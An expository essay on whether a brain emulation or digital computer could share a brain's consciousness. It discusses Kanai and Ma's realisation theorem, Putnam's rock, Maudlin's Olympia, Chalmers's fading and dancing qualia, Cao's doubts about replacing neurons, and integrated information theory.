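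### Four ways a machine can relate to a brain

In June 2026, Kanai and Ma gave the syllogism its most exact form by defining "the same organisation". They distinguish four relations that people often treat as one.

| Relation | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer interprets the machine's states as standing for the target's | A climate model whose numbers a forecaster reads as pressure and wind |
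| Implementation | Some matching of the machine's physical states to the states of a computation gets every transition right, for all the inputs and disturbances that the computation covers | A machine that lists its inputs, if an observer adds up the list to read off a counter's state |
| Intrinsic realisation | The machine implements the computation, and the matched states are real differences within the machine that affect how it responds to disturbance | The four-position dial that emulates the counter |
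| Duplication | The machine has the target's organisation and also its relevant physical make-up | An atom-for-atom copy of a brain |

Whether a machine is an external simulation depends on how somebody interprets it, so calling it a simulation doesn't determine which of the other relations it satisfies. A computer could be an external simulation of a brain and also realise the brain's organisation. Kanai and Ma hold that consciousness requires intrinsic realisation, that external simulation isn't enough, and that duplication isn't necessary.

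Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" differently, to mean a match in outputs. Their "emulation" is close to an implementation, so it need not be an intrinsic realisation.

### The realisation relation and the theorem

Let B be a brain and M a machine. Kanai and Ma sort the physical states of each into groups and treat each group as one state. The grouping has to be intrinsic, which means roughly that physical processes carry the system from group to group, that interventions have lawful effects on it, and that the present group and the input together fix the next group. M realises B if the states, inputs, interventions and possible readouts of the two systems pair up one-to-one, so that

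h(next_B(s, a, i)) = next_M(h(s), h(a), h(i))

Here s is a state of the brain, a is an intervention, i is an input, and h translates each of these into its counterpart in the machine. On the left, the brain takes a step and we translate the result, while on the right we translate first and then the machine takes the step. Both sides must give the same result for every combination of s, a and i. A similar equation for readouts requires every probe of the brain to have a matching probe of the machine that shows the matching record.

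For example, suppose the counter is at 1, someone forces it to 3, and it then receives an input of 1. It goes to 0. The partner of that intervention is turning the dial from east to west. An input of 1 then takes the dial to north, the partner of 0.

Kanai and Ma also require M to be a real, running system that includes whatever parts of the body and surroundings belong to the target. A film of a brain fails because altering one frame has no effect on the next, and a connectome stored on a disk fails because it doesn't do anything. They leave open whether an ordinary digital computer can pass. They have worked out the mathematics only for systems with finitely many states, separate time steps and no randomness, which can describe a brain only approximately.

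The preservation theorem is short. Let Q be a property relevant to consciousness, and let K(X) be the intrinsic organisation of a system X. Kanai and Ma assume that Q(X) = F(K(X)), where F gives the same result for any two systems with matching organisation. If M realises B, then K(M) matches K(B), so Q(M) = Q(B).

This is the original syllogism with a much better second premise. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that its conclusion follows "almost immediately from the definitions", and say they intended this. The substantive parts of the argument are the assumption about Q and the definition of realisation. Kanai and Ma don't claim to explain why any organisation should come with experience.

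They claim to have shifted the burden of proof, so that a critic must now identify what the emulation lacks. They are right that calling the emulation a "simulation" doesn't settle whether it is conscious. But the theorem doesn't show that the critic must argue first, since anyone who asserts premise 1 also has to argue for it.

Premise 1 can also be made too easy to accept. Kanai and Ma say that if metabolism or electromagnetic fields turn out to matter for consciousness, they belong in the target structure. Then almost anyone who thinks consciousness is physical could accept premise 1, and the argument would move to premise 2, where a critic could point out that a computer has no metabolism. Maudlin (1989) made the same complaint in *Computation and Consciousness* about loosely defined functionalism, which is bound to succeed at some level if physicalism is true. People can usefully disagree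 about premise 1 only if "organisation" means a pattern that different materials could share.

Kanai and Ma also don't say at which level to look for the pattern. A system can have several intrinsic groupings, some coarser than others, and their paper gives no rule for choosing among them, though integrated information theory does. They reply that the theorem holds at whatever level one chooses. That's true, but applying it to an actual emulation requires choosing one.

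### What if the copy is slightly wrong?

No emulation will match a brain exactly, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate theorem. It uses a distance between two organisations, d_K, and a distance between two experiences, d_Q. They assume that experience is stable, in the sense that

d_Q ≤ L × d_K

where L is a constant that limits how much difference in experience a given difference in organisation can make. If L is 2 and the emulation's mismatch is 0.01, its experience differs from the original's by at most 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. If L is 500, the limit is 5. On a scale where 1 is the difference between ordinary experience and none at all, a limit of 5 rules out nothing.

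The answer therefore depends on L. To estimate L, a researcher needs pairs of systems for which she knows both distances, and L must be at least as large as the largest ratio between the two distances. She could start with human brains by giving volunteers small doses of an anaesthetic, measuring how their brains' organisation changes, and asking how their experience changes. Suppose all her ratios are below 2.

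Now she adds an emulation whose mismatch with its original is 0.01. If silicon can support experience just as neurons do, the difference in experience should be no more than 0.02. If silicon can't support experience, the difference is 1, the ratio of that difference to the mismatch is 100, and an L of 2 was far too small. Her measurements on volunteers would be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, she would have to measure the emulation's experience independently, which would make the theorem unnecessary.

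Setting the mismatch to zero shows why the human data can't support the deduction. The inequality becomes d_Q ≤ L × 0 = 0, so two systems with the same organisation must have the same experience, whatever they are made of. This is premise 1, so anyone who assumes a finite L for a class that includes both brains and computers has already assumed premise 1.

L might be too large to be useful even when comparing brains. If consciousness disappears abruptly at a certain dose of anaesthetic, two brains on either side of that threshold could differ very little in organisation but completely in experience. Kanai and Ma reply that if tiny physical differences have large effects on experience, d_K must take account of them. But choosing d_K in this way requires knowing which physical differences matter to experience. Kanai and Ma also allow that no meaningful d_Q may exist.

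### Does a rock have the right organisation?

Another objection to premise 1 is that everything might have the relevant organisation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind.

Chalmers sets out the argument by comparing a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because changing radiation from its surroundings always leaves some trace. We can therefore use "a" for every state the rock passes through in the odd-numbered minutes and "b" for every state in the even-numbered ones. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the machine does. With other groupings, the rock could match any machine that takes no inputs. So if running the right program is enough for a mind, and that program takes no inputs, the rock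 has a mind.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's labels only describe what happened. A system implements a program only if it *would* also have done what the program specifies in other circumstances. If a cloud had cooled the rock at 12:03, the rock might not have gone into state b. There is also nothing in the rock that corresponds to states the machine could have entered but didn't.

He then finds that this reply isn't strong enough. An object can meet the requirement for any inputless machine if it contains a clock (a part that reliably steps through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays at whatever setting someone gives it). Even a scratched rock might have a dial. Adding inputs makes the requirement harder to meet, but an object that has a dial and records its inputs still implements every machine that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A program that always prints 0 would then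 also count as one that tests whether each input is prime and prints 0 either way. The same problem arises with the machine that lists its inputs and leaves the counting to an observer.

Chalmers's solution is to require that the system's state be made up of the states of separate components, which are in different places, can vary independently and affect one another as the program specifies. A brain has billions of such components. The old trick would now work only if every component recorded the state of every other component at each step. A system with three components would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. Chalmers admits that such a system is still logically possible, and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it.

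Requiring separate places may also exclude too much. Computers often use virtual memory, which moves data around, so an emulated neuron might have no fixed location in its host. Chalmers suggests describing the whole memory system as one larger machine and then relating the emulated machine to it mathematically. Some such repair seems necessary, because it would be odd if the way a computer manages its memory could determine whether an emulation running on it had a mind.

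Kanai and Ma use interventions to argue that the rock doesn't implement the two-state machine. An engineer can switch the machine from A to B and watch it continue from there. Nobody can do the same to the rock, because "a" is only a list of what the rock happened to be doing during certain minutes. Chipping or heating the rock won't make it continue as the machine would.

These answers exclude actual rocks, but they make consciousness depend on what a system would have done in situations that never arose. Bishop (2002) challenges this in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by reviving a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a program. If a computer's pain depended only on that sequence, rocks would feel pain too. To avoid this conclusion, functionalists must hold that what the system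 would have done also matters. Chalmers accepts this, and says that a videotape of his life could go through the right sequence without being a cognitive system.

### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin asks how machinery that does nothing could affect a toothache. He begins with a machine called Klara, which runs a program assumed to produce a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, where full means 1 and empty means 0. On one run, Klara visits the troughs in a particular order, filling some and emptying others.

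Maudlin rearranges the troughs in that order and builds a simpler machine, Olympia, an arm that moves along the row and fills or empties the same troughs. The arm would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't computing anything of interest.

Next he gives Olympia a spare copy of Klara for each step. A block of wood jams each copy's gears, and a chain connects the block to a float in one of the troughs. If a trough holds something unexpected, its float moves and pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over. Olympia would now respond correctly to any contents, so on the usual definition it runs the toothache program. But on the original run every trough holds what it should, so none of the floats or spare copies moves.

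Someone who thinks minds are computations must say that the arm has a toothache with the spare copies but not without them, though exactly the same things happen during the run either way. Maudlin imagines the chains rusting a little more each time Olympia runs. On this view, the toothaches end once the chains are too weak to pull out the blocks, even though no chain has ever had to pull anything. He thinks brains raise the same problem. Suppose two recordings of a brain show every neuron firing identically, but somebody cut an unused synapse between the recordings. The computationalist would have to allow that the person might have been conscious during only one of them.

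All this threatens premise 1 less than it first appears to. Maudlin says his argument leaves open whether brains made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious, because their parts really do act on one another. He objects to the view that a program's structure is enough for consciousness even when most of that structure is idle. But causal organisation includes how parts would respond if disturbed, so a functionalist still has to say which parts' responses count.

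Philosophers have answered Maudlin in several ways. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, denies that Olympia computes, because in a real computation the input is an active cause of what the machine does, and the water in the troughs doesn't make Olympia's arm do anything. *Conscious Computations* argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the computations that carry it out. *Olympia and Other O-Machines* grants that Olympia computes but puts it in a different class from ordinary Turing machines, because it only reproduces a pre-programmed series of changes.

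Kanai and Ma's reply resembles Barnes's. They count a system's response to a disturbance only if the part that would produce the response is also at work in the actual run. A memory register that a computer reads and rewrites at every step qualifies, but Olympia's spare copies don't, because the run would be the same without them.

This reply works for an emulator that recalculates every neuron's voltage at every step, including neurons that aren't firing. It is less clear how it applies to one that saves time by skipping neurons that have received no signals. For a few milliseconds, a skipped neuron is as idle as one of Olympia's spare copies, yet it would be strange if a programmer's shortcut removed part of someone's mind. Kanai and Ma could say that the neuron's stored voltage will matter when the next signal arrives, but then they would need to say how soon it must arrive. The reply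 deals with Olympia but does not fully settle how active the parts of a conscious system have to be.

### Would a successful emulation support premise 1?

Premise 1 requires multiple realisability. Sandberg and Bostrom expected apparent success with emulation to be "persuasive evidence" for it. Whether such success would be persuasive depends on what the critics predicted.

An observation supports one view over a rival only if the observation is more likely under that view than under the rival. Suppose someone thinks functionalism and a biological view of consciousness are equally probable, and under both views a good emulation has a 95% chance of behaving like the original. If the emulation does behave like the original, the two views remain equally probable. A thousand more successes would not change that, as long as each was equally likely under both views.

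A successful emulation would count against critics who expected it to fail. Such a critic might hold that consciousness depends on physics no computer can calculate, and that this physics also affects what people say and do. On that view, an emulation should go wrong somewhere. Sandberg and Bostrom list the computability of brain activity among the assumptions that emulation could test. If the critic gave success a 20% chance and a functionalist gave it 90%, then after a success, someone who started with even odds between the two views would move to 4.5 to 1 in favour of functionalism.

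Kanai and Ma suggest a more systematic programme, in which researchers would take a theory of consciousness, identify the internal variables it treats as important, disturb them, and see whether the predicted effects appear in different subjects, tasks and substrates. This can test the theory in human subjects, because people can say how their experience changed. Repeating the experiment on a computer would test premise 2, that the computer has the organisation the theory describes. It would support premise 1 only if researchers had separate evidence about what the computer experienced.

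### What experiments on brains leave out

Neuroscientists have plenty of evidence that experience depends on brain activity. Anaesthetics can remove it, and stimulating particular areas can produce pains or visual experiences. But all these experiments change the brain's organisation while the substrate remains living neurons. No experiment on a living human brain has kept the organisation fixed and varied the substrate.

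| | Living neurons | Another substrate |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisation unchanged** | An undisturbed brain | A faithful emulation, which nobody has built for a human |
| **Organisation changed** | A brain under drugs, stimulation or injury | An ordinary computer |

Experiments so far have varied how living neurons are organised, but haven't replaced them with another material. Their results fit equally well with the claim that consciousness depends on organisation and the claim that it depends on organisation *in living neurons*, so they don't show whether the same organisation in another material would be conscious.

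Some ordinary cases look like exceptions, but in each the brain remains living tissue. The brain constantly replaces its own molecules, but with others of the same kinds. A cochlear implant lets its users hear by doing the work of damaged cells in the ear, but its electronics only stimulate the nerve that leads to the brain.

Building a faithful emulation would supply the missing case, but researchers would still need to know what it felt, if anything. Chalmers's "fading qualia" and "dancing qualia" thought experiments are meant to avoid this problem by changing the substrate a few neurons at a time in a person who can describe her experience.

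## What does replacing neurons one by one show?

Critics of functionalism find it absurd that water pipes could feel anything, or that the population of China could jointly have an experience by passing messages in the pattern of a brain's neurons (Ned Block's example). Functionalists answer that it is just as hard to see how 10^11 cells in a skull could have experiences, and yet they do. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) tried to resolve this dispute by imagining a person whose neurons are replaced with silicon chips a few at a time, and asking what she experiences along the way.

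Philosophers use the word "qualia" for what experiences are like, such as the redness of red. A system with the same organisation as a conscious person would have absent qualia if it felt nothing, and inverted qualia if its experiences were different, say blue where the person has red. Chalmers argues that neither happens. He holds that experience, like addition, is an organisational invariant, which means that any system with the same organisation has it too. The organisation must be specified in enough detail to settle everything the system would do or say in any circumstances, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient. The two systems must also be in matching states at the time, because otherwise a sleeping twin would count as a copy of someone awake.

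### Fading qualia

If silicon can't support experience, there could be a robot with Chalmers's exact organisation and no experience. Chalmers imagines a series of systems between himself and this robot.

In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny converters on the chip turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's output into the signals the neuron would have sent. When a second chip replaces the neuron next door, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the converters between them can be removed. The block of chips grows, with converters only at its edge, until no neurons remain. If other brain cells matter to how the brain works, chips replace those too.

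Every system in the series behaves just as Chalmers would. At a basketball game, all of them exclaim at the players' bright red and yellow uniforms. But the first has vivid experiences and the last has none, so experience must either vanish at a single step or fade gradually over many steps.

If experience vanished at a single step, a surgeon could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron in and out. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because no known fundamental law of nature has a jump of this kind. Even in physical systems where a tiny cause has a huge effect, the effect passes through the values in between.

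If experience faded instead, someone about halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see tepid pink where Chalmers would see bright red, hear a distant rumble instead of the crowd, and feel a twinge instead of a throbbing headache. Joe would still say that the uniforms are bright red and complain about the noise. If judging is a matter of how the brain is organised, he would also sincerely judge that what he says is true. He would be wrong about almost everything he was experiencing and unable to find out. Falling asleep is different, because people's brains work differently as their experience fades, and they don't go on believing that they are wide awake. Chalmers thinks that a case like Joe's is very unlikely, so Joe's experience probably hasn't faded, and the robot is probably conscious.

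### Could Joe be that wrong?

The argument assumes that a conscious being who is rational, is attentive and has the right concepts can form roughly accurate judgements about its own experience. Chalmers presents this as an empirical fact and doesn't claim that it is logically necessary.

Searle had already described a patient whose beliefs about her experience, unlike Joe's, stay accurate but no longer control what she says. As the chips go in, she realises that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in her head could hold the belief that she is going blind. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and Searle can hardly say that the chips hold the belief. This seems right, unless beliefs can change while everything in the brain carries on as before.

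The other option is to accept that Joe is wrong. Some people who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can still see, a condition called Anton syndrome. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's objection that something is wrong with Joe, since the processes he uses to examine his own experience are misfiring completely. Calling these processes healthy because they have the same organisation as a healthy person's assumes that only organisation matters, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen agrees that this is a gap in the argument, though he wouldn't be surprised if somebody found a way to close it.

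A related problem is that all the evidence for Chalmers's assumption comes from people with ordinary brains. Suppose experience depends both on what neurons do and on their being neurons. An ordinary brain is always made of neurons, so experience changes only when their activity changes, and the person can usually notice. We would therefore expect ordinary people to be fairly good judges of their experience whether or not the material matters. Joe is the first person whose brain has changed in material while its activity has stayed the same.

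Both sides also expect the fully silicon robot to claim vivid experiences, and the critic thinks it is mistaken. Chalmers says this is less strange than Joe's mistake, because there would be nobody inside the robot to be wrong. But the same organisation produces Joe's judgements and the robot's, and it's hard to see how faint experience would make Joe's any more reliable.

A critic of the fading argument must accept an odd consequence, but I don't think this gives her much reason to reject her view if she already accepts that the robot would be sincerely mistaken. Chalmers calls his own argument a plausibility argument and not a proof.

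### Neither fading nor vanishing

Mogensen tries to avoid both options Chalmers offers. Suppose the admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. Partway through, there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue. But it never becomes a statue of someone else, and Aristotle's features never blur.

Suppose that a vivid experience of a basketball game is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity, spread across much of the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is *brain* activity. So halfway through, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. He never sees tepid pink, so he is never a clearly conscious person who is wrong about what he sees. We also can't truly say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended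 his experience.

Some philosophers think every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, in which case one neuron does make the difference. Mogensen thinks even this is less strange than it sounds. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright until there is no sentence left. An experience might grow fainter in the same way, while what it represents stays vivid to the end.

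This reply requires borderline cases of consciousness. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, think there can't be any, because either there is something it is like to be a system or there isn't. Mogensen answers that consciousness presumably evolved by small steps, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious animals is also hard to believe.

Mogensen's reply has a second, larger problem. Suppose the surgeon replaces all the neurons that handle vision and then stops. Someone who thinks that experience needs neurons would presumably say that Joe can now hear the crowd but sees nothing, so Joe would again be badly wrong about his own experience. Mogensen has to deny this. He holds that the parts of an experience exist only because the whole does, so Joe's hearing can't carry on by itself while his vision goes. This means that if it is unclear whether the whole pattern still counts as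 brain activity, it is also unclear whether Joe feels his headache, even though none of the neurons involved in pain have been replaced. In the working-paper version of *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) called his dependence on this assumption about parts and wholes the greatest weakness of his reply.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, it doesn't rule out inverted qualia. Someone halfway to seeing blue where he used to see red may still see bright colours and all the differences between them, so he isn't making Joe's mistake. Chalmers therefore has a second argument.

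Suppose a silicon copy of Chalmers sees blue where he sees red, and divide the replacement of his brain into ten equal steps. If the total change from red to blue is more than ten times the smallest change a person could notice, at least one step must produce a noticeable change. For that step, a surgeon builds the silicon circuit, installs it in Chalmers's head next to the neurons it would replace, and adds a switch that connects either the circuit or the neurons to the rest of his brain.

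Chalmers imagines looking at an apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. By assumption, his experience jumps between red and blue. But the two circuits affect the rest of his brain in exactly the same way, so he doesn't react or judge that anything has happened. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that a rational person paying full attention could miss this than that Joe could be wrong about his faded colours. The same set-up can be used to argue against absent qualia, with experience jumping between vivid and faint. In 1995 he considered the dancing argument stronger than the fading one, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the fading one.

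Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, give one reason for doubt. They accept that it is very implausible that someone would experience a change without noticing it, but they deny that anyone in the story experiences one. One system includes the neural circuit and sees red, and another includes the silicon circuit and sees blue. When the switch flips, the second system takes over from the first. The experience changes from red to blue, but it doesn't follow that either system experiences the change.

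To experience a change in colour, a person has to compare the present colour with a remembered one. Van Heuveln and colleagues suggest that the brain remembers a colour partly by reactivating the machinery it used to see it. If so, the silicon circuit also supplies the remembered colour once it takes over. The apple looks blue, and the person remembers it as always having looked blue. Van Heuveln and colleagues also describe a version in which the switch instantly destroys the whole brain and creates a copy in the other material. The new silicon brain would be just the same if the old one had never existed, so nothing in it could register a difference between the old experience and the new one.

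I think this defeats the argument as Chalmers tells it, but a small modification may rescue it. Suppose the surgeon replaces only the circuit that handles the left half of the visual field and leaves it connected. If colour experience depends on the material of the local circuit, the person now experiences the apple as blue on the left and red on the right, with an edge down the middle. He sees both halves at once, so he doesn't need memory to compare them, yet he still reports a plain red apple. A critic would have to accept that he is badly wrong about what he is seeing at that moment, or say with Mogensen that experience doesn't divide up in this way. Both replies were already available against the fading argument, so the dancing argument may add little to it except that it also covers inverted qualia.

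Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, is willing to say that the person whose neurons are replaced is wrong about his own experience. He doesn't find it absurd that introspection should miss a real difference in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same. One of his readers replied that Chalmers called such a mistake implausible, not inconceivable. But if introspection is one part of the brain receiving signals from another, it is hard to see how it could detect a difference when the signals are the same.

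Chalmers makes a good supporting point that the molecules in our neurons change all the time without affecting what the neurons do. If experience depended on such details, our own qualia could be changing now and we would never know. He thinks organisation is the only principled place to draw the line between changes that matter and changes that don't. But a critic can draw it elsewhere, by saying that experience needs living neurons and that a neuron with a few new molecules is still a living neuron.

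Chalmers remarks that surgeons might one day carry out the experiment, but that there would be little point, because everyone knows the result. He would report that the apple stayed red, and he would come away surer than ever that organisation determines experience. But someone who thinks that his colours were dancing would predict exactly the same report, so he would have no good reason to be surer. (Susan Schneider has proposed a test for consciousness that also involves putting chips into a living person's brain.)

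### A law of nature, not of logic

Even if both arguments succeed, they establish less than many functionalists would like. Chalmers concludes that the right organisation produces experience with natural necessity, meaning that it always does so in a world with our laws of nature. He allows that an unconscious silicon copy of him is logically possible, in the sense that its description contains no contradiction. The arguments can't rule out that possibility, because they start from the observed fact that brains like his are conscious, which isn't a truth of logic.

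He calls this view "nonreductive functionalism" because it holds that organisation determines experience without reducing experience to organisation. Someone could accept it and still believe that experiences are non-physical properties which the laws of nature attach to certain systems.

The weaker conclusion is enough for brain emulation, since any emulation people build will be subject to our laws of nature. Chalmers also admits that the dancing argument doesn't cover some cases. A person might not notice very small shifts in colour, or changes at the edge of vision where they aren't paying attention. Differences in speed are another exception, which matters because emulations may well run slowly. A surgeon can't connect a slow circuit to a brain running at normal speed and expect the person to carry on as usual. One could slow down both systems and then compare them, which leaves only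 the possibility that speed by itself changes experience, and Chalmers thinks that would be arbitrary.

### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

All this assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that this is much less likely than philosophers have thought, because neurons do far more than send all-or-nothing electrical signals.

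Some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue and affects cells they have no synapse with. ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, also serves as a signal between them. Astrocytes, which textbooks used to describe as support cells, help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as startle responses. A neuron's activity also changes the neuron itself, and Cao counts such changes as part of its output because they affect how it will respond later. A replacement would have to take in and give off the right chemicals and change itself in the right ways, all at the right speed. Very few things other than a neuron could do this. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes a similar conclusion from Mazviita Chirimuuta's *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), that a perfect equivalent would have to be "something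 more like a duplicate".

Chalmers answers this kind of objection by pointing out that his principle is conditional. It says that if a silicon system has the brain's organisation, it has the brain's experiences, which is still true if no silicon system can have that organisation. Cao agrees that her claim is compatible with the principle. But the principle would then be useless to anyone who hopes to be emulated, because no emulation would satisfy its condition.

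The difficulty is greatest in the middle of the series. Chips next to living neurons must exchange real chemicals with them, but a chip surrounded by other chips need not. In a complete emulation, nitric oxide is a set of numbers in the model. (Cao doubts that this would be practical for everything, because simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computing power.) It might therefore be possible to emulate a whole brain but impossible to build Joe, whom the fading argument requires. Chalmers replies that gradual replacement must be possible between at least some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for organisation to determine experience only in those. This reply is fair if the obstacle is something like a lack of room in the skull, but weaker if no electronics could ever replace a neuron among other neurons.

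Several laboratories have begun to test whether artificial neurons can behave like real ones. The oldest well-known example is the silicon neuron that Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas described in 1991, an analogue chip whose physical dynamics imitate those of a neuron. They injected current into the chip and compared its voltage with recordings from a real neuron of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, but did not replace any neuron with it. The chip produced the same pattern of spikes, although *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* reproduces the two traces with a voltage scale ten times larger for the chip than for the neuron. In 2019 Kamal Abu-Hassan and colleagues used recordings from neurons in the hippocampus and the breathing centres to set the properties of each artificial ion channel in their own chips. Those chips responded almost identically to the real neurons under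 many patterns of injected current.

In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to living ones. They worked with the circuit that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach, whose neurons normally fire in regular, alternating bursts. They isolated some of these neurons, which disrupted the rhythm, and then connected them to an analogue electronic neuron through an artificial synapse that passed current in both directions. They judged the match by whether the circuit's usual rhythm returned. It did, even when the electronic neuron would have fired irregularly on its own.

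In 2020, Scott Keene and colleagues studied chemical signalling by growing dopamine-releasing cells on an organic electronic device that took the place of the receiving half of a synapse. Dopamine from the cells caused a lasting change in how well the device conducted, as a signal can strengthen or weaken a real synapse. The team also got the device to recover by imitating the way a synapse clears away used dopamine.

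These results count against the idea that only a near-duplicate could do *any* of a neuron's work, since the lobster's circuit worked with a substitute that shared none of its chemistry. But restoring a rhythm is an easy test to pass. If a part that fires irregularly on its own still restores the rhythm, the circuit is tolerant, but that is little evidence that the part matches the missing neuron in other respects. The silicon neurons matched real ones in their response to current, which leaves out most of Cao's list, and Keene's device dealt with one chemical at one kind of junction. Cao is fairly optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and doubts only that it will work for everything a brain does at once. All of these experiments tested only function, and nobody measured whether the lobster's circuit had any experience before or after the substitution.

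### From many chips to one computer

Chalmers's robot has a separate chip for every neuron. A brain emulation would more likely be a program that starts from a finished scan and runs on an ordinary computer.

One difference is that an emulation would not have been produced by gradual replacement. This probably matters little for whether it is conscious, because the gradual series is a way of comparing two systems, and the system at the end has the same organisation however it came about. History may matter more for whether the emulation is the same person, and Chalmers limits his switch to a small part of the brain because replacing half of it at once might create somebody new.

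The more serious difference is that a general-purpose computer has no separate part for each neuron. Chalmers has an extension of his argument that covers this. Imagine that tiny people replace the neurons, each doing one neuron's job. They then begin to double up, with one person doing the work of two and keeping written notes on the state of each, until a single person does everything with an enormous pile of notes. This is more or less a processor with a memory. Behaviour and judgement stay the same at every step, so if experience faded on the way, somebody would again be in Joe's position. Chalmers concludes that the final system has experiences, *provided* that it preserves the causal organisation, even if only among marks on paper. (The experiences would belong to the system as a whole and not to the person with the notes.)

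But it isn't obvious that doubling up preserves the causal organisation. When each neuron has its own chip, the chips act directly on one another and all work at the same time. With a single processor, one neuron's record affects another's only when the processor reads the first, follows its instructions and rewrites the second. Similarly, the valves in Searle's water-pipe example affect one another only through the man who operates them. Chalmers's extension works if the records and the processor together count as preserving the organisation, but it fails at the first doubling up if the parts have to act on one another directly.

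The argument supports too much if it avoids this question by relying on self-knowledge alone. Suppose the surgeon replaces a woman's whole visual system with a vast lookup table that always gives the right output. The rest of her brain is untouched, and she judges that the uniforms are bright red. If a rational person can't be badly wrong about her experience, she does see bright red, even though the lookup table is organised nothing like a visual system. Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that she sees red, because the organisation has changed, but the assumption he uses to defend the principle does. So either that assumption is too strong or seeing red requires much less organisation than the principle suggests.

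Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another, treats the two kinds of hardware differently. Kanai and Ma cite a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues that, under this theory, a stored-program computer could reproduce every function of another system without sharing its experience.

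## Which theories deny consciousness to a perfect emulation?

Several theories imply that an emulation running on an ordinary digital computer would lack the original's experience, even if it reproduced every neuron's state and every response correctly. The theories differ on what the computer is missing, and therefore on whether an emulation on a different machine could have that experience.

| Position | What an ordinary computer lacks | Hardware that might have it |
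|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Physical parts that act on one another as neurons do | A silicon brain with a separate, directly connected unit for each neuron |
| Biological naturalism | Life | Something that produces and maintains itself |
| Biological computationalism | Continuous processes that interact at every scale | A machine, not necessarily organic, whose physics does the computing |
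| The observer argument | Any computation of its own | Anything with the right physical make-up |
| The no-go theorem | Room for consciousness to affect what happens | Hardware that nobody has forced to follow a specification |

Accepting or rejecting functionalism doesn't determine whether someone thinks digital computers could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a functionalist can deny this possibility if she thinks the relevant computation must be analogue. Someone who rejects functionalism can still think a digital computer could be conscious if its hardware has the right architecture.

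### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, list five features that they think every experience has: it exists for its own subject, is specific, is unified, has definite limits, and has a structure. They turn each feature into a requirement on a system's cause-effect power, its capacity to affect and be affected by itself.

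To measure this power, a researcher treats the system as a set of units that are either on or off. She puts the units into every possible state and records the probabilities of what follows. She then finds the division of the system that least reduces its power over its own past and future states. The power lost in that division is the system's integrated information, φs.

Suppose two lamps are wired so that each copies the other at every tick of a clock. If the left lamp is on and the right one is off, the right one will certainly be on at the next tick. Cutting the wire from left to right and letting chance decide what the right lamp does lowers the probability that it comes on from 1 to 1/2. On a simplified version of the measure, this is a loss of log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. Cutting the other wire also loses 1 bit, so the pair is integrated. If the right lamp copied the left but sent nothing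 back, φs would be zero, because the left lamp would not depend on the right one.

In IIT, a set of units is a complex if its φs is higher than that of any set that overlaps it, and only complexes are conscious. A complex's cause-effect structure consists of the causes and effects of each subset of its units and how those causes and effects overlap. Tononi and his colleagues identify this structure with the experience itself. Its form explains what the experience is like, and its total, Φ, is the amount of consciousness.

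Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs of small systems. Each pair consisted of a simple network of on-off units and a basic stored-program computer (one that keeps its instructions in memory) that simulated the network. The computer matched the network's function perfectly, but *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes its cause-effect structure as fundamentally different. Findlay and colleagues also showed that this holds whatever function the computer simulates. They infer that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

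The mismatch arises because the two lamps act directly on each other, while the numbers that represent them in a computer's memory affect each other only through the processor, which would swap any two numbers in the same way. Loading a different network changes the contents of memory but not the wiring. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the computer as a whole would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran.

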